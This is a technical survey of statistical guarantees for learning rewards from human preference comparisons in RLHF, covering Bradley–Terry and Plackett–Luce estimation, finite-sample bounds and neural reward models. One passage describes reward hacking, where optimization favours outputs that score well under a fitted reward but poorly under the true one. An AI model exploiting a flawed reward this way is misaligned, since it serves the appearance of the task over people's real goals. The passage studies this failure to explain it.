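# Provable guarantees for learning rewards and values from human preference data

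## Comparisons, rewards and values: the terms and the kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People look at two or more outputs and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm fits a numerical score, the reward, to their picks, and a second algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs score highly. The method is useful where nobody can write the objective down as a formula, and developers have applied it to language models, image generators, games and robots. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011, roughly a decade before the name RLHF appeared.

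Statisticians and learning theorists have asked whether the fitted reward approaches the true reward as comparisons accumulate. The true reward is a function that the theory assumes underlies people's choices. Much of their work concerns offline preference data, meaning records of choices collected before learning starts, with no chance to collect more.

### The pipeline and its two mathematical settings

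InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI described in 2022, set the usual training pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides this pattern into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers. They then collect comparisons between the model's responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to increase the expected reward of the model's responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect and an unrestrained optimizer would exploit its mistakes.

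Liu and colleagues give an example of a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. Another model's answer was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, and this second answer won. The reward model learns from the prompt, the two answers and which one won. The comparison doesn't include a numerical score for either answer.

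Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers can train a separate reward model with the ordinary tools of supervised learning, test it in isolation, and use it to score behaviour that no person has labelled. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model, but it relies on the same model of how people choose.

Theoretical work uses one of two settings. In a contextual bandit, a state s (for a language model, the prompt) is drawn from a fixed distribution, the system takes one action a (the response), it earns a reward r(s,a), and the episode ends. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In a Markov decision process, the environment moves after each action to a new state, with a probability that depends on s and a. An episode has H steps, and H is called the horizon. The sequence of states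 and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. With H = 1, the Markov decision process reduces to the bandit (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*). Many papers instead let the sequence run forever and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In that case, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H.

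Longer episodes call for more than the reward. Three functions describe what a policy can expect:

- V^π(s), the value function, is the expected return from state s onward when π picks every action.
- Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the first action is a and π picks all the later ones.
- A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), the advantage, is the gain from starting with a instead of following π from the outset.

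A clarifying question may earn an assistant little reward for that turn and still have a high Q, because it makes the later turns go better. A bandit has no later turns, so Q equals r. Averaging V^π over the starting states gives J(π), the value of the policy. The suboptimality of a learned policy is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one, both under the true reward.

### What a comparison reveals

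To get from choices to rewards, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature starts from the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit Zermelo with introducing it in 1929, for the playing strengths of competitors, and Bradley and Terry with formalizing it in 1952. Under this model response a beats response b with probability

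P(a beats b | s) = σ(r(s,a) − r(s,b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The link function is the sigmoid σ, an S-shaped curve that turns a reward gap into a choice probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Its inverse turns a choice probability p into a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. When people compare whole trajectories, the usual model replaces the reward with each trajectory's return.

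Suppose the data hold n independent comparisons, and in the i-th one, on prompt sᵢ, response aᵢ beat response bᵢ. The logarithm of the probability of all these outcomes together is

L(r) = Σᵢ ln σ(r(sᵢ,aᵢ) − r(sᵢ,bᵢ)).

The maximum likelihood estimate is the reward function in the chosen family that maximizes L(r). For rewards that are linear in known features, finding it is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

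Rewards enter the formula only as differences. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of data could detect the change. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that if the shift is c(s) on prompt s, the value of every policy changes by the average of c(s). An absolute value estimated from comparisons is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen baseline. The shift doesn't change the difference in value between two policies, or the advantage.

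Comparisons of action sequences determine the reward less fully. Take any function Φ of the state that has the same value at every starting state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a complete trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, so every return changes by the same constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to exactly these changes and arbitrary changes on transitions that can never occur in an episode. None of these changes affects which policies are optimal in the same environment, so the ambiguity is harmless to someone who wants an optimal policy there. Comparisons of trajectory fragments, down to a single step against no step at all, would remove the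 ambiguity.

The same paper also shows, less intuitively, that noise in a judge's choices carries information about the size of the gap between two options' returns. With noise, a slightly better option wins only slightly more often, whereas a judge who always picked the option with the higher return would reveal only an ordering. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the noise having precisely the assumed form.

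### One pair, one hundred comparisons

If people compare a and b 100 times independently and a wins 73 times, the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward gap is ln(73/27), or about 0.99.

Its precision follows from a formula for the information in a comparison, which Liu and colleagues give: each one contributes in proportion to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the probability that a wins. With n comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is

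1/√(n·p(1 − p)),

which for p = 0.73 and n = 100 is about 0.23. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.55 to 1.44.

If a instead wins 99 of the 100 comparisons, the estimated gap rises to ln 99, about 4.6, and the standard error rises to about 1.0. The size of the gap is far less certain even though people agree far more, because each vote now has a larger effect on the estimate. Going from 98 wins to 99 moves it by 0.70, while going from 72 to 73 moves it by only 0.05. At this level of agreement, bringing the standard error back down to 0.23 would take about 2,000 comparisons. If a wins all 100, no finite estimate exists, because a larger gap always makes the data more probable. Fang and colleagues explain that with many items, the same failure occurs whenever one can split the items into two groups such that no item in the first ever beats an item in the second.

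Near-unanimous choices establish which response is better, but not by how much. The size of the difference matters once an algorithm trades one reward off against another.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

A theorem about preference data may guarantee that the fitted model recovers the choice probabilities, that the fitted reward is close to the true one apart from undetectable shifts, that the estimated value of a given policy is accurate, or that the learned policy is good. None of these guarantees implies another without further conditions.

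Where the sigmoid is nearly flat, a small error in the predicted probability can correspond to a large error in the reward gap. If a model puts the chance of a win at 0.999 when the truth is 0.99, its probability is off by less than one percentage point, but its reward gap is off by 2.3.

It is easier to get from rewards to values if the reward is accurate everywhere. Chen and colleagues show that if two rewards differ by at most ε for every state and action, any policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The same reasoning gives a bound of Hε over a finite horizon. Most guarantees for fitted rewards are weaker because they bound an average error over the comparisons in the data, and a policy may reach states and actions with little data. A policy's estimated value can still be right when the reward is wrong for some states and actions, if the policy never reaches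 them or the errors cancel.

An accurate value estimate for one policy named in advance gives no assurance about a policy that an algorithm selected because its estimate was highest, because such selection favours overestimates. Liu and colleagues describe this as the statistical core of reward hacking, in which optimization finds outputs that score well under the fitted reward and poorly under the true one. Zhu and colleagues give examples in which the reward estimate converges in a norm weighted by the data, but the policy that takes the highest-scoring action has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one.

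If the fitted reward is within ε of the true reward for every response, then in a bandit the response with the highest fitted reward has a true reward at most 2ε below the best. The fit can overrate the chosen response by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε. Whether an error matters depends on how the reward will be used, and a good policy does not require an accurate reward. For example, if three responses have true rewards 3, 1 and 0 and fitted rewards 10, 1 and 0, choosing the highest fitted reward still selects the best response.

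### Consistency, finite-sample bounds and asymptotic normality

The guarantees also differ in how they depend on the amount of data. Consistency means that the estimate converges to its target as the number of comparisons grows without limit, but it does not bound the error for any finite number of comparisons. For the single pair, the fraction of wins converges to the true p, so the estimated gap converges to the true gap.

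Consistency needs a more careful definition when there are many items. Classical results concern a fixed list of items that people compare repeatedly. In RLHF, most prompt–response pairs are unique, as *ResponseRank* (2025) observes, and researchers estimate a function that all the pairs share. Fang and colleagues survey theory in which the number of items grows with the data. In that setting, the average error can vanish while the error for some individual item stays large. Uniform consistency, a stronger property, rules this out. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses "consistency" more loosely, for guarantees that allow the choice model to be wrong and include additional terms for the resulting error.

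A finite-sample bound limits the error after a stated number of comparisons, with a stated probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, implies that after 100 comparisons the observed fraction of wins lies within 0.136 of the true p with probability at least 95%. For 73 wins, this puts the reward gap between 0.38 and 1.86. That interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one from the standard error because the guarantee uses no approximation and must hold for every p.

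Asymptotic normality means that the error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as the sample size n grows. One can estimate the variance of that distribution, which justifies standard errors such as the 0.23 above. The approximation can be poor at any particular n. With 99 wins out of 100, it gives an interval for the gap of roughly 2.6 to 6.6, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives 2.9 to 8.3. Normality also tends to need stronger conditions than consistency. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove uniform consistency for a wide range of comparison designs, but add a balancing condition to show that estimated differences between items are asymptotically normal.

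Chen and colleagues favour finite-sample theory for reinforcement learning because classical asymptotics hold the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon fixed as the data grow, and in modern applications those quantities are enormous. A Berry–Esseen bound combines the two approaches by limiting how far an estimate's distribution can be from the normal distribution at a given sample size. Chen and colleagues present one for estimating a policy's value from observed rewards, but it is informative only once the sample size exceeds a polynomial in the number of states.

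### The recurring assumptions

Five assumptions come back throughout this literature, in stronger and weaker versions.

- Choice model: people choose with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula, or another stated link function, assigns to the reward gap.
- Realizability: the true reward belongs to the family that the algorithm fits, for instance linear functions of known features.
- Bounded rewards: rewards stay within a known range, which keeps choice probabilities away from 0 and 1.
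- Independent samples: the outcome of one comparison has no influence on the outcome of another.
- Coverage: the data contain enough of the situations and actions that the policies of interest would produce.

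## Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood when the features are fixed

The best-understood case is a reward that is linear in features known in advance. Zhu and colleagues write it as

r(s,a) = θᵀφ(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a).

Here φ(s,a) is a list of d numbers describing response a to prompt s, and θ is a list of d weights to learn. For a language model, φ usually comes from the last hidden layer of the pretrained network, so fitting θ means training one new layer on top. Liu and colleagues give d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, which changes φ, and the linear theory doesn't cover that.

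Every feature vector has length at most L and the true weight vector θ* has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. The algorithm searches only among weight vectors of length at most B, so an estimate exists even when one response wins all its comparisons.

### The theorem

For the i-th comparison, let xᵢ = φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) − φ(sᵢ,bᵢ) be the difference between the features of the two responses, in an order that doesn't depend on which one won. Under the Bradley–Terry model aᵢ wins with probability σ(θ*ᵀxᵢ). Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate from n independent comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

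‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- Σ is the matrix (1/n)(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ), and ‖v‖_Σ is √(vᵀΣv). Written out, the square of the left-hand side is the average of (θ̂ᵀxᵢ − θ*ᵀxᵢ)² over the data. It is the mean squared error in the reward gap, taken over the pairs that people actually compared.
- d is the number of weights and n the number of comparisons. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.
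- δ is the probability that the bound fails. Because it enters through a logarithm, extra confidence is cheap: going from δ = 5% to δ = 0.1% raises log(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 6.9.
- γ is the smallest slope that the sigmoid can have at any reward gap within the allowed range.
- C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. Zhu and colleagues give no value for it, so the theorem establishes how the error shrinks but doesn't supply an error bar.

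The result requires the outcomes to be random but not the pairs, so it holds for any list of pairs, however lopsided, as long as earlier votes did not influence which pairs came later.

No other method could improve on the ratio d/n by more than a constant factor. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for separate items with no shared features, and Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument applies to their setting. Shah and colleagues also found that asking people for numerical scores gives the same dependence on d and n, even though a score is a real number and a comparison yields at most one bit. Only the constant differs, depending on how noisy each kind of judgement is.

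### Why it holds

The proof works with the loss ℓ(θ), which is the negative log-likelihood divided by n. It has three steps.

The first step shows that the loss curves upwards in every direction that the comparisons cover. Along a direction v, its second derivative is the average of σ′(θᵀxᵢ)·(vᵀxᵢ)², where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid:

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

Rewards lie between −LB and LB, so a gap between two of them lies between −2LB and 2LB. The slope is smallest at the ends of that range, where it equals

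γ = 1/(2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB)).

The second derivative is therefore at least γ‖v‖²_Σ, so moving from θ* to θ* + Δ changes the loss by at least the gradient at θ* times Δ, plus (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ. This step relies on the reward being linear, which makes the loss convex in θ.

The second step shows that the gradient of ℓ at the true parameter θ* is an average of noise terms. Let Vᵢ be the outcome of the i-th comparison (1 if aᵢ won, 0 if not) minus the true probability that aᵢ wins. The gradient is then −(1/n)(V₁x₁ + … + Vₙxₙ). The Vᵢ are independent, have mean zero and are at most 1 in absolute value, so the terms in the sum largely cancel.

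The n noise terms can shift the fit only through the d weights, so most of the noise has no effect on it. The squared dual norm of the gradient, taken with respect to ‖·‖_Σ, is VᵀMV, where X is the matrix with rows xᵢ and M is 1/n times the projection onto the column space of X. That space has at most d dimensions, so the trace of M is at most d/n. A standard inequality for quadratic forms then bounds VᵀMV by a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

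The third step combines the first two. Since θ̂ minimizes the loss, ℓ(θ̂) is no larger than ℓ(θ*). With Δ = θ̂ − θ*, this means the curvature term (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ is no larger than the decrease from the linear term, which is at most the size of the gradient times ‖Δ‖_Σ. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ bounds the error by 2/γ times the size of the gradient, which is the theorem.

### What the weighted norm leaves out

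Suppose φ has two entries, a response's accuracy and its length, and the two responses in every recorded pair have the same length. Then the second entry of every xᵢ is zero, so every weight on length fits the data equally well. An error in that weight also adds nothing to ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ, so the bound can be tiny even though the estimated weight is arbitrary.

In their lemma, Zhu and colleagues replace Σ with Σ + λI for any λ > 0, where I is the identity matrix, and add λB² under the square root. The new norm is positive for an error in any direction. But the added term comes only from the assumption that θ̂ and θ* both have length at most B, which puts them at most 2B apart. In a direction that no comparison covers, the bound therefore gives no information beyond that assumption.

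Thin coverage has a milder version of the same effect. For a new pair of responses with feature difference x, the error in the estimated reward gap is at most

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

The second factor is large when x points in a direction that few comparisons cover. If 1% of the pairs differ by one unit in length and match in accuracy, and the rest match in length, the factor for a one-unit difference in length is 10. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone still collecting data could ask next about the pair for which this factor is largest. With offline data, the pairs are already fixed. Their example of a badly chosen policy depends on a direction that only one comparison covers.

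Comparisons also can't determine the weight on a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, because the feature cancels in every xᵢ. Changing that weight shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, which comparisons can't detect, as described in the previous section.

### Separate items and the comparison graph

The older ranking literature has no shared features. Each of d items has its own reward, which corresponds to a φ with a 1 in the item's own position and zeros elsewhere. One can draw the data as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two that people compared. The squared norm then becomes

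‖v‖²_Σ = the sum, over all compared pairs (j,k), of (share of comparisons on that pair) × (v_j − v_k)².

This is zero whenever v has the same value at both ends of every line. If the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two items, the only such v is a constant shift of all the rewards, and requiring the rewards to sum to zero removes it. If the graph falls into two parts, adding any constant to every reward in one part leaves the likelihood unchanged. Shah and colleagues therefore assume a connected graph throughout. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, stress that no amount of further data of the same kind would settle how the items in one part rank against those in the other.

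For a fixed set of items, a connected graph is also enough for consistency, as long as the number of comparisons on every line grows to infinity (Han and colleagues cite this as a known result). Without the limit B, the estimate can still fail to exist in a finite sample, for the reason given in the previous section. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the probability of this failure by N(N − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^m for N items with at least m comparisons on each compared pair, where κ is the ratio of the largest e^r to the smallest. With 10 items and κ = 10, the bound is 0.7% at m = 100 but 77% at m = 50.

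Some connected graphs determine the rewards much more precisely than others. With 101 items of equal reward and 10,000 comparisons, 100 on each of 100 pairs, the estimated reward gap within each pair has a standard error of 0.2.

- In a star, where people compare every item with one central item, the gap between any two outer items is the sum of two compared gaps. Its standard error is 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28.
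- In a path, where people compare each item only with its neighbours in a line, the gap between the two ends is the sum of 100 compared gaps. Its standard error is 0.2 × √100 = 2.

Shah and colleagues prove general rates for the total squared error across all d rewards. The error grows as d²/n, the best possible rate, for the star and for the design that compares every pair equally often. The worst-case error grows at least as fast as d³/n for the path and for the "barbell", which compares every pair within each of two groups and a single pair across them. With two groups of 50 and comparisons spread evenly over these pairs, about four of 10,000 comparisons would be of the pair that joins the groups.

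Han and colleagues bound the error in the gap between each pair of items by treating the graph as an electrical network in which every comparison is a one-ohm resistor. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is the square root of the resistance between the two items, plus a remainder that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. Longer chains of comparisons increase the resistance, and parallel routes reduce it. In the example above, the resistance is 1 ohm between the ends of the path and 0.02 ohms between two outer items of the star.

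Whether two items can be compared through a chain of other comparisons depends on the choice model. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between a and c is the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, so a and c need not be compared directly. Weaker models lack this additivity. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) treats the noisy sorting model, in which the better item wins with the same probability however large the difference. Under this model, consistent estimation is impossible on some connected graphs, including any in which a fixed fraction of the items are never compared with each other. One example is the star, in which every comparison involves a central item. These comparisons can be used to determine which items rank above the central item and which rank below it, but not the order within either group.

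If each response counted as a separate item, preference data for language models would fail the connected-graph condition. People compare responses to the same prompt, so the graph would break into one piece per prompt. Shared features connect the prompts, because a comparison on one prompt informs the weights that apply to all the others. The graph then doesn't need to be connected, but the feature differences xᵢ must span every direction in which the reward has to be accurate.

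### How the bound depends on the size of the rewards

The constant γ is the product p(1 − p) for the most lopsided choice the assumptions allow, and it shrinks exponentially as LB grows. To keep the bound the same, n must grow in proportion to 1/γ².

| LB | Largest reward gap | Chance that the better response wins at that gap | 1/γ | Comparisons needed, relative to LB = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 1 |
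| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 35 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 5.3 million |

Zhu and colleagues state the lemma with LB in the exponents, which would make 1/γ only about 150 at LB = 5. The exponents should be 2LB, as in their proof, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by up to 2LB.

Much of this growth comes from the method of proof. The proof uses the smallest possible slope for every comparison, even those between responses of nearly equal reward. It also treats every vote as equally noisy, although votes vary little when one response is strongly preferred. For a single pair at the largest allowed gap, the standard error from the previous section is 1/√(nγ), whereas the theorem's bound scales as 1/(γ√n). At LB = 5, the second expression is about 150 times the first.

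Bong and Rinaldo avoid the worst-case constant by measuring the information in the comparisons at the true rewards. Their bound depends on the reward gaps between items that people compared, and a large gap between two items that were never compared doesn't enter it directly. They also object that the restricted estimator requires knowing B, which analysts seldom do. However, Shah and colleagues prove that every estimator's worst-case error grows without limit if the rewards can be arbitrarily large, so some dependence on the size of the rewards is unavoidable.

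### Rankings of several responses

Labellers often rank more than two responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports rankings of between 4 and 9 responses for each of about 33,000 training prompts. In the usual model for such data, Plackett–Luce, the labeller picks each response as the best with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, then picks the next best from those remaining by the same rule, and so on. If three responses have e^r equal to 4, 2 and 1, the ranking in that order has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38.

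Under this model, the chance that one response ranks above another doesn't depend on what else is in the list. In the example, the first response ranks above the second with probability 4/6, as in a direct comparison. When K = 2, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

One natural way to fit a reward to rankings of K items is to maximize the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the complete rankings. Another is to split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and maximize the Bradley–Terry likelihood, treating the pairs as independent. InstructGPT's developers used the second method, which turns a ranking of 9 items into 36 pairs.

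The pairs from a ranking are not independent. If a ranks above b and b above c, then a must rank above c, yet splitting the ranking into pairs counts that third result as new evidence. A ranking of 9 items can carry at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5, bits, compared with 36 bits for 36 independent comparisons. InstructGPT's developers ran into this problem in practice. When they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch.

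The split estimator still converges to the true reward. Each pair on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the gradient of the split log-likelihood averages zero at the true reward. The dependence between pairs affects only the spread of the estimate. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, explain this another way for the case where each item has its own reward. The split estimator picks the rewards that make each item's expected rank, averaged over the lists it appears in, match its observed average rank. Han and Xu prove that both estimators are consistent and asymptotically normal as the number of items grows, under conditions on how well the rankings connect the items.

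For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues bound both errors by the same d/n expression as before, where n is now the number of rankings instead of pairs. Their bound for the full likelihood has an additional factor of K², which they think comes from a loose analysis. Both proofs, as printed, mistakenly bound the squared length of the whole noise vector by a multiple of d, although the vector has nK(K − 1)/2 entries. The projection argument from the pairwise proof corrects this without changing how the bounds depend on d and n.

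Other forms of feedback give similar results. Shah and colleagues show that the error still shrinks as d/n when people only pick the best of m items, and that m changes only the constant. They cite advice from psychology to ask people about no more than seven options at a time. InstructGPT's longest lists exceed that limit.

Zhu and colleagues show that the full likelihood has the smaller asymptotic variance of the two estimators, as general theory predicts for a maximum likelihood estimate under a correct model. They also ran a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9, drawing the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution and using between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimators converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9. The simulated labellers followed Plackett–Luce by design, so the experiment doesn't test whether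 people rank this way.

The full likelihood's advantage can be small. In Han and Xu's simulations, the split's standard deviation was only slightly larger. By their formulas, it is about 3% larger at K = 4 and 7% larger at K = 9 when all the rewards are equal. Uncertainty also takes much less computation to calculate with the split, because the variance formula for the full likelihood runs over every possible ordering. For lists of eight, according to Han and Xu, the full likelihood takes 720 times as much computation.

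Standard errors computed from rankings split into pairs have to account for the dependence between those pairs. The textbook formula assumes independent votes, so it makes the estimates look too precise. When the rewards are equal, Han and Xu's expressions imply that the true variance for rankings of K responses is (K + 1)/3 times what that formula gives, so with nine responses the correct standard error is about 1.8 times as large.

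## Reward models that are neural networks

When developers train the whole network and not just its last layer, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters. The loss may not be convex, so the proof for fixed features no longer applies.

### A bound that stops shrinking

Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to rewards that depend smoothly on the parameters θ. Let g be a limit on the gradient of the reward with respect to θ, and c a limit on its second derivative, or curvature. With probability at least 1 − δ,

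‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (c/γ + c·g·B)·B²).

Here d is the number of trained parameters, and Σ is computed from differences between the gradients of the two rewards at θ* instead of feature differences. A linear reward has c = 0, so the bound reduces to the earlier theorem. For any other reward, the second term under the root stays the same size as n grows, so the bound doesn't prove that the parameters converge. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to obtain a bound that goes to zero.

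For neural networks, the parameters need not converge, because different parameters can produce the same reward. A network that multiplies its input by θ₁ and then by θ₂ computes the same reward at (1, 2) as at (2, 1). Both settings fit any dataset equally well, yet the weighted distance between them is not zero. Larger networks have many such duplicates, since swapping two hidden units together with their connections does not change the reward.

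These duplicates don't harm the reward. Zhu and colleagues show that θ* still minimizes the expected loss when the reward is nonlinear. The expected loss equals a constant plus the average divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, so every minimizer predicts the true probabilities on the pairs that people compare. Theorists therefore bound the error in a network's predictions instead of in its parameters.

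### Counting the candidate rewards

The simplest such bound assumes a finite list of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Suppose a wrong candidate gives probability q to an outcome whose true probability is p. The quantity

h² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q))

measures how far apart the two predictions are. For one comparison, the square root of the candidate's likelihood divided by the true reward's likelihood has mean 1 − h². Over n independent comparisons the means multiply to at most e^(−nh²), where h² is now the average over the data. By Markov's inequality, this also limits the probability that the wrong candidate fits the data at least as well as the true reward.

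Adding up these probabilities over the list shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate with h² above ln(N/δ)/n fits worse than the true reward. The maximum likelihood estimate cannot be one of them. Since (p − q)² ≤ 2h²,

average of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² ≤ 2·ln(N/δ)/n.

The bound depends on the number of candidates in the list only through its logarithm, so squaring that number roughly doubles the bound. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states its guarantees for finite lists in the same way and notes that covering numbers extend them to infinite classes.

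A covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them. A bracketing number is the smallest number of pairs of lower and upper limits, at most ε apart, such that every reward in the class has its choice probabilities between the limits of some pair. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that for pairwise choices the two numbers are of the same order. For linear rewards with d weights, the logarithm of either is at most of order d·log(1/ε). *LEASE* (2024) uses a bound of this type with ε = 1/n, which for linear rewards gives an error of order d·log(n)/n, only a factor of log(n) above the d/n of the linear theorem.

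Counting the functions a network can represent gives too loose a bound for large networks. A network with p weights stored in 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16p) functions, so ln N is at most about 11p. With 4,096 weights and a million comparisons, the bound on the mean squared error is about 0.09, which allows a typical error of 30 percentage points. With a billion weights and the same number of comparisons, the bound is about 22,000, which is uninformative because a squared error in a probability cannot exceed 1.

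Converting the result into an error in reward gaps makes it larger still. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) multiplies the logarithm of the bracketing number by 98κ², where κ measures how flat the link function can get. If κ is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope, 98κ² is about 8,900 even when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

### Smoothness in place of a count

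Another approach assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that preference datasets typically contain only N/2 comparisons for N responses, whereas estimating a separate score for every response would require at least on the order of N·log N comparisons.

Sun and colleagues train a network on top of a fixed embedding. If the true reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding, the network's predicted choice probabilities converge to the true ones, and the predicted reward gaps then converge over a large part of the embedding space. The error in a reward gap is approximately the error in the choice probability p divided by p(1 − p), which is small when the rewards are far apart, so they recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards.

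Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, go on to bound the suboptimality of the policy that picks the action with the highest fitted reward. Their theorem assumes the following:

- There is a finite set of actions, and the comparisons connect them well enough, in the sense of the comparison graph described earlier.
- For each action, the reward is a function of d inputs with smoothness β. Roughly, β counts how many derivatives the function has.
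- The best action usually wins clearly. For any alternative action and any t below ½, the share of prompts on which the best action wins with probability at most ½ + t is no more than a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)).

The margin parameter α lies between 0 and 1. When α is near 0, the last condition rules out almost nothing. At α = ½, halving t halves the permitted share of close calls. As α approaches 1, the permitted share falls to zero.

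Luo and colleagues first show that the squared error of the fitted reward, summed over actions and averaged over prompts, shrinks as n^(−β/(d + 2β)). They then prove that the suboptimality is at most this squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), times a constant. Together, apart from logarithmic factors, these give the rate

n^(−β/[(d + 2β)(3 − 2α)]).

With β = 2 and d = 10, halving the bound takes about 2 million times as much data at α = 0, and about 128 times as much when α is close to 1.

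The first of these figures can be improved. As described earlier, the chosen action's shortfall is at most the sum of the errors in two fitted rewards. The expected suboptimality is therefore at most √2 times the root mean squared error. This bound grows as the power ½ of the squared error, whereas Luo and colleagues have the power ⅓ at α = 0. Treating prompts with small and large reward margins separately extends this argument to the power 1/(2 − α).

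| α | Extra data to halve the bound, Luo and colleagues | Extra data with the power 1/(2 − α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 million times | 16,384 times |
| ½ | 16,384 times | 1,450 times |
| approaching 1 | 128 times | 128 times |

Clear preferences still help, but much less than the original theorem suggests. The squared-error rate may also be improvable, since the best achievable rate in ordinary regression for functions this smooth is n^(−2β/(d + 2β)).

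Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of ambiguous labels in a simulation with two actions. In 10% to 80% of the training comparisons, they replaced the true choice probabilities with random values between 40% and 60%. Suboptimality on clean test data rose as they replaced more of them. But the true reward and its margins stayed the same, so the experiment measures the damage from corrupted labels and doesn't test the margin condition.

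The finite set of actions is a serious restriction for language models, where every possible text is an action. With |A| actions, the theorem's connectivity constant is at most 2/(|A| − 1), so the bound on the squared error grows at least as fast as |A|^(3/2). Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the reward as one function of the joint embedding of prompt and response. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) combines a flexible function of the features with a separate score for each item to capture differences that the features miss.

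### When a low loss implies a correct ranking

Sun and colleagues observe that a reward model used to pick the best of several generated responses only has to rank them correctly. The relevant error is then the share of comparisons in which the model picks the wrong winner. Training cannot minimize this share directly because it jumps whenever two scores swap order. Developers instead minimize a smooth substitute, usually the logistic loss (the negative log-likelihood used so far).

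*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a classical result that relates logistic loss to accuracy without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. If a model's expected logistic loss is e above the lowest that any function could achieve, its accuracy is at most √(2e) below the best possible. With an excess loss of 0.01, accuracy could still be about 14 percentage points below the best possible. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point requires an excess loss of no more than 0.00005.

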